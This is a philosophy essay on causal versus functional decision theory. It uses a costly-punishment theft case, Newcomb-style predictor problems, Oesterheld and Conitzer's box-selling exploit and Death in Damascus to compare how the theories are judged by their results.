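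On Greene's more careful reading, they claim only that the predictor rewards people whom she expects to take one box, and that taking one box is irrational. She doesn't reward irrationality as such, because she doesn't check for it. The same goes for the offender in the theft case, who doesn't check whether punishing him would be rational.

The causalist therefore answers that the victim doesn't have the same opportunities as most punishers, who end up with 0 because nobody steals from them. Once she has discovered a theft, she can only choose between −50 and −55, so she takes −50. She would probably be better off if she had been a punisher, but punishing now would not make her better off.

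James Joyce, another defender of CDT, illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He says that on Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Refusing the bill won't raise your balance, so everyone who accepts is $1,000 richer than if she had refused.

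Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one can't dismiss a theory's success by saying that the problem rewards irrational choices, when the dispute is about which choices are irrational. They are right that that dismissal would beg the question. But the causalist can also argue, without mentioning irrationality, that punishing leaves the victim 5 worse off than letting the theft pass. Someone who argues from results needs a reason to set that comparison aside.

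### Which victims to compare

Both sides can appeal to the same figures. Suppose 1,000 punishers and 1,000 non-punishers each meet an offender whose predictions are right 95 percent of the time.

| Victims | Punishers | Non-punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Suffered a theft | 50 people, −55 each | 950 people, −50 each |
| Suffered no theft | 950 people, 0 each | 50 people, 0 each |
| Everyone, on average | −2.75 | −47.5 |

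Non-punishers are 5 better off than punishers among people who suffered a theft, and the two groups do equally well among people who didn't. Yet punishers are 44.75 better off overall, because so few of them suffer a theft. Schwarz makes the same observation about people who already face a blackmailer's demand.

A medical example shows when each comparison is appropriate. Suppose a vaccine prevents most infections but makes the remaining ones slightly worse. A study of infected people alone would make it look harmful. Anyone deciding whether to have the vaccine should compare all vaccinated people with all unvaccinated people, because the vaccine is meant to prevent infection. A doctor choosing a treatment for someone who is already ill should look only at infected patients.

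Causalists think the victim's position after a theft is like the doctor's. In their view, becoming a punisher was one choice, if it was ever a choice, and punishing this thief is another. Under FDT they are a single choice, because the decision the victim makes on discovering the theft is the one the offender tried to predict. Which row of the table matters depends on whether she is making one choice or two, and that can't be determined from the figures.

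Schwarz prefers to compare the theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. On this test, discovering a theft counts as one problem for each theory, and CDT does better by 5. The test doesn't take into account that followers of CDT face this problem nineteen times as often. Schwarz acknowledges that he can't prove his test is the better one.

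Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill's critique of FDT, defends the opposite choice. He holds that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind some way of predictably putting agents into it, and should judge agents by how they deal with that whole process. In the theft case, the process includes the offender's reading of the agent, so on this view the average over everyone is the right figure. Schwarz would reply that how a person came to be in a situation is generally irrelevant to what she should do in it. Neither position follows from premises the other side accepts.

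### Good acts and good dispositions

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that "gets the most utility" is too vague to support a theory. He finds that Yudkowsky and Soares apply the phrase to people who follow a theory throughout their lives, to average results when a problem recurs, to results within the class of fair problems, and even to results in possible worlds other than the agent's own.

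MacAskill explains that philosophers can evaluate acts, characters, rules or ways of deciding, and that the best of one kind need not go with the best of another. They also distinguish the standard that makes something right from the method people should use to meet it. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose to one who followed rules of thumb about developing her pieces. MacAskill takes CDT to be a standard for acts. The claim that FDT's followers do better is about a method of deciding, so it doesn't contradict CDT.

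As for the beloved daughter, he says that a parent's hope should depend on what the world is like and what the parent knows. A mother who hears that her daughter will soon meet the offender should hope that her daughter follows FDT. If the mother learns instead that the offender has already stolen from her daughter, she should hope that her daughter follows CDT and saves the 5.

MacAskill prefers a view he calls global causal decision theory, which judges each thing, including dispositions and acts, by its own effects. On this view, the victim should have been disposed to punish, because the offender would have stayed away when he read her disposition. But she should not punish him now, because doing so brings her nothing. Like Lewis, MacAskill sees no paradox in a rational disposition that leads to an irrational act.

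MacAskill also offers the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who is certain what each option will give her should choose the one that gives her most. This would settle the theft case, because the victim knows she will have −50 if she doesn't punish and −55 if she does. In MacAskill's own example, you must take one of two boxes. You can see a bomb in the left one that will burn you to death if you take it. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box, and she makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice has no other effects. FDT recommends the left box, because people who would take it almost never find a bomb in it.

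Most people will find this much harder to accept than punishing a thief, though the structure is the same. Another commenter pointed out that the bomb case doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If it saw no bomb, you could take the left box when it looks empty and the right box when it doesn't, and a theory like FDT would recommend doing so. The theft case isn't ambiguous in this way, because the offender predicts how the victim would respond to a theft she knows about.

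Demski rejects Guaranteed Payoffs. He says the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's prior, the probabilities she assigns before learning which situation she is in. MacAskill objected that someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has discovered that she likes hummus better, would have to keep choosing avocado. Demski answered that the policy "choose whichever you turn out to like" does better by her prior than "always choose avocado", so she should have hummus. This meets the objection, because learning what she likes changes which sandwich she should choose without changing how good the policy is. The victim's policy can also depend on what she discovers. But by her prior, a policy of letting thefts pass is worth −47.5, and a causalist does not consider that a reason to lose another 5 today.

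### Success as the standard

Greene tries to make the appeal to results precise. His thought experiments assume that the agent's beliefs match the real chances and that she can calculate without limit, so neither error nor slow thinking affects the comparison. He also requires that rewards and punishments make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. Dropping this condition, he says, would be like concluding that a flu treatment is useless because someone poisoned all the patients who received it.

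The costly punishment case meets these conditions, and so does Newcomb's Revenge. Greene's condition is weaker than the one Yudkowsky and Soares use, because his allows an outcome to depend on what the agent would do elsewhere. He suspects that no theory does best in every problem his conditions allow, but he would still count a theory as a better guide to rationality the more it outperforms others in the problems under study.

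Greene tests theories instead of acts because he thinks rationality should not be a handicap. False beliefs, weak muscles and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want. But if two agents are equal in these respects and have the same goals, he finds it odd that the more rational one should tend to do worse. Causalists have to accept that this sometimes happens, and Greene thinks they should say so plainly instead of blaming the predictor.

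Greene doesn't claim to have refuted people who care only about what acts bring about. He says they have no puzzle to solve. His standard also doesn't simply favour FDT. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, her choice of decision theory can't have influenced it, and comparing followers of different theories would test whatever produced those followers rather than how well they decide. His standard therefore wouldn't apply to an offender who made his prediction from a family's history before the victim was born. Under FDT, she should still punish him if he had worked out how she would decide.

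Two of the earlier theories Greene reviews would fail some victims for other reasons. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to a plan she made when it was the best one available. This doesn't help a victim who had never thought about thieves before the offender read her. Under Christopher Meacham's theory, people should do what they would have bound themselves to do given their initial beliefs, before any evidence. If those beliefs leave it open whether the offender has already made his prediction, the advice depends on how probable that seemed, and Greene doubts that such probabilities are definite enough to use.

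An online debate in June 2026 covered many of these points. A critic of FDT argued that each theory does best by its own measure, since CDT gets people the most utility that their acts can cause and FDT gets them the most that can depend on their decision procedure. Others replied that his examples of FDT's followers doing badly were unfair, because one of them relied on a government that tortured people for believing the theory. A participant on the critic's side asked why a follower of CDT who can't bind herself in any other way should be able to decide to follow FDT. This is a good question to ask about the theft case, because if she can switch theories before the reading, CDT already recommends switching, and if she can't, she can't act on other people's success.

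The debate also revived the suggestion that an agent can't be sure she isn't the predictor's simulation. Suppose the offender steals only if a detailed model of the victim lets the theft pass. If she is the model, punishing will save the real victim 50, and if she is the real victim, she will lose 5 by punishing. A follower of CDT who cared about the real victim would then punish if she thought it more than 1 in 11 likely that she was the model. The critic replied that he was conscious and a simulation need not be. Someone answered that if the two differed noticeably, the simulation would predict him badly. The argument doesn't apply to most offenders, because a thief who judges a victim by her face isn't running a model that could reason about whether it is a model. The argument also adds concern for the real victim to the agent's values, since a purely selfish model wouldn't care what happened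 to anyone else.

### Losing money by choice

The causalist answer depends on the victim having no good option left. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a buyer who does have a good option. A seller offers him two boxes for $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. He knows that her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

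The box he buys contains money only if she was wrong, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. He loses 25 cents on average by buying and would lose nothing by walking away, but CDT tells him to buy. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities, before choosing, that she predicted he would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither.

- The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂.
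- The second box contains money with probability p₀ + p₁.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + p₀. At least one of the sums is then a half or more, and the corresponding box seems to be worth at least $1.50. His choice can't affect what is in the box, so under CDT buying it looks like a gain of at least 50 cents. As soon as he has paid, he will agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

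In a second version, the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer foresees that on Tuesday he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so CDT recommends paying the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

These cases are stronger objections to CDT than costly punishment is. The theft victim can blame the offender for leaving her with −50 or −55, and she can't get back to 0, whereas the buyer could keep 0 and gives it up. His critics also don't need to compare him with people who had better opportunities, because everyone gets the same offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that Newcomb's problem may never arise in real life, whereas a seller who can make money from followers of CDT has good reason to look for them. Thieves have the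 same reason to look for followers of CDT, so the theft case is as pressing as theirs on this point.

A value for justice wouldn't protect the buyer. He might hate dealing with people who exploit him enough to give up $1 to avoid it. But if the seller charges $3 a box and puts in $9, the buyer's expected gain according to CDT is at least $1.50, so he still buys.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several ways to defend CDT, including denying that anyone could predict the buyer. But the seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. If she is right about which box he will take 60 percent of the time, she can put $2.25 in the other one and pay out an average of 0.4 × $2.25 = $0.90 for each dollar she receives. People are at least that predictable in some games. One computer program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people won 61 percent more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million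 rounds. The buyer could choose by tossing a coin, but the seller might watch for that and empty both boxes if he does.

Another defence is that CDT can properly give different advice at different times, as it does about the gunman before and after the prediction. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

CDT might also be revised. Under one revision, a buyer would consider several sets of probabilities and judge each box by the least favourable set he takes seriously. He would then buy neither box, and could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The theft victim would still let the theft pass, because she is certain of her payoffs. A second revision would have people follow whatever plan CDT would have favoured at the start. This prevents the certain loss, but the buyer would still lose 25 cents on average in the original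 offer. It would also have the victim punish if she had made some trivial decision, such as whether to eat a peppermint, before the offender read her, and perhaps not otherwise.

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a 2020 article by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, gives a related example. Death has predicted, without error, which city you will be in tomorrow and will wait for you there. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you value your life at $1,000. CDT gives no stable advice, because the more confident you are of going to one city, the better the other looks. On Joyce's treatment, deliberation ends with you 50.05 percent confident of staying. If you then chose with a mental coin weighted to match, you would flee almost half the time, and each time you would have paid $1 to die in Aleppo. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a follower of CDT would refuse to pay $1 for a truly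 random coin, even though it would give her an even chance of surviving. Schwarz denies that CDT goes wrong in such cases, and said in 2018 that he knew of no case where the theory, properly spelled out, gives bad advice.

The buyer's loss looks more clearly like a mistake than the victim's restraint does. Someone could abandon CDT because of the boxes and still think the victim should leave the theft unpunished. On evidential decision theory, for example, the buyer should buy neither box and the victim should not punish.

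### Accepting the verdict or rejecting it

A defender of CDT can say that the original victim is right to take −50, in which case the defender doesn't need the justice term. The argument from results refutes this position only if an act is no better than the disposition behind it.

A defender who thinks the original victim ought to punish has a harder task. CDT told her not to, so he must explain why the fault lay in her values and not in the theory. Changing either one would have saved her the same amount:

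| | Follows CDT | Follows FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −47.5 | −2.75 |
| Penalty of 8 for unpunished thefts | −2.75 | −2.75 |

The figures are expected material payoffs. They show that selfishness combined with CDT lowers those payoffs, but not that the selfishness is to blame. He might say that selfishness is a fault anyway. It may be a moral fault, but a theory that takes people's aims as given can't call her choice a mistake on that ground. And the victim who values justice at 8, but whose thief would cost 13 to punish, doesn't have this fault and loses just as much.
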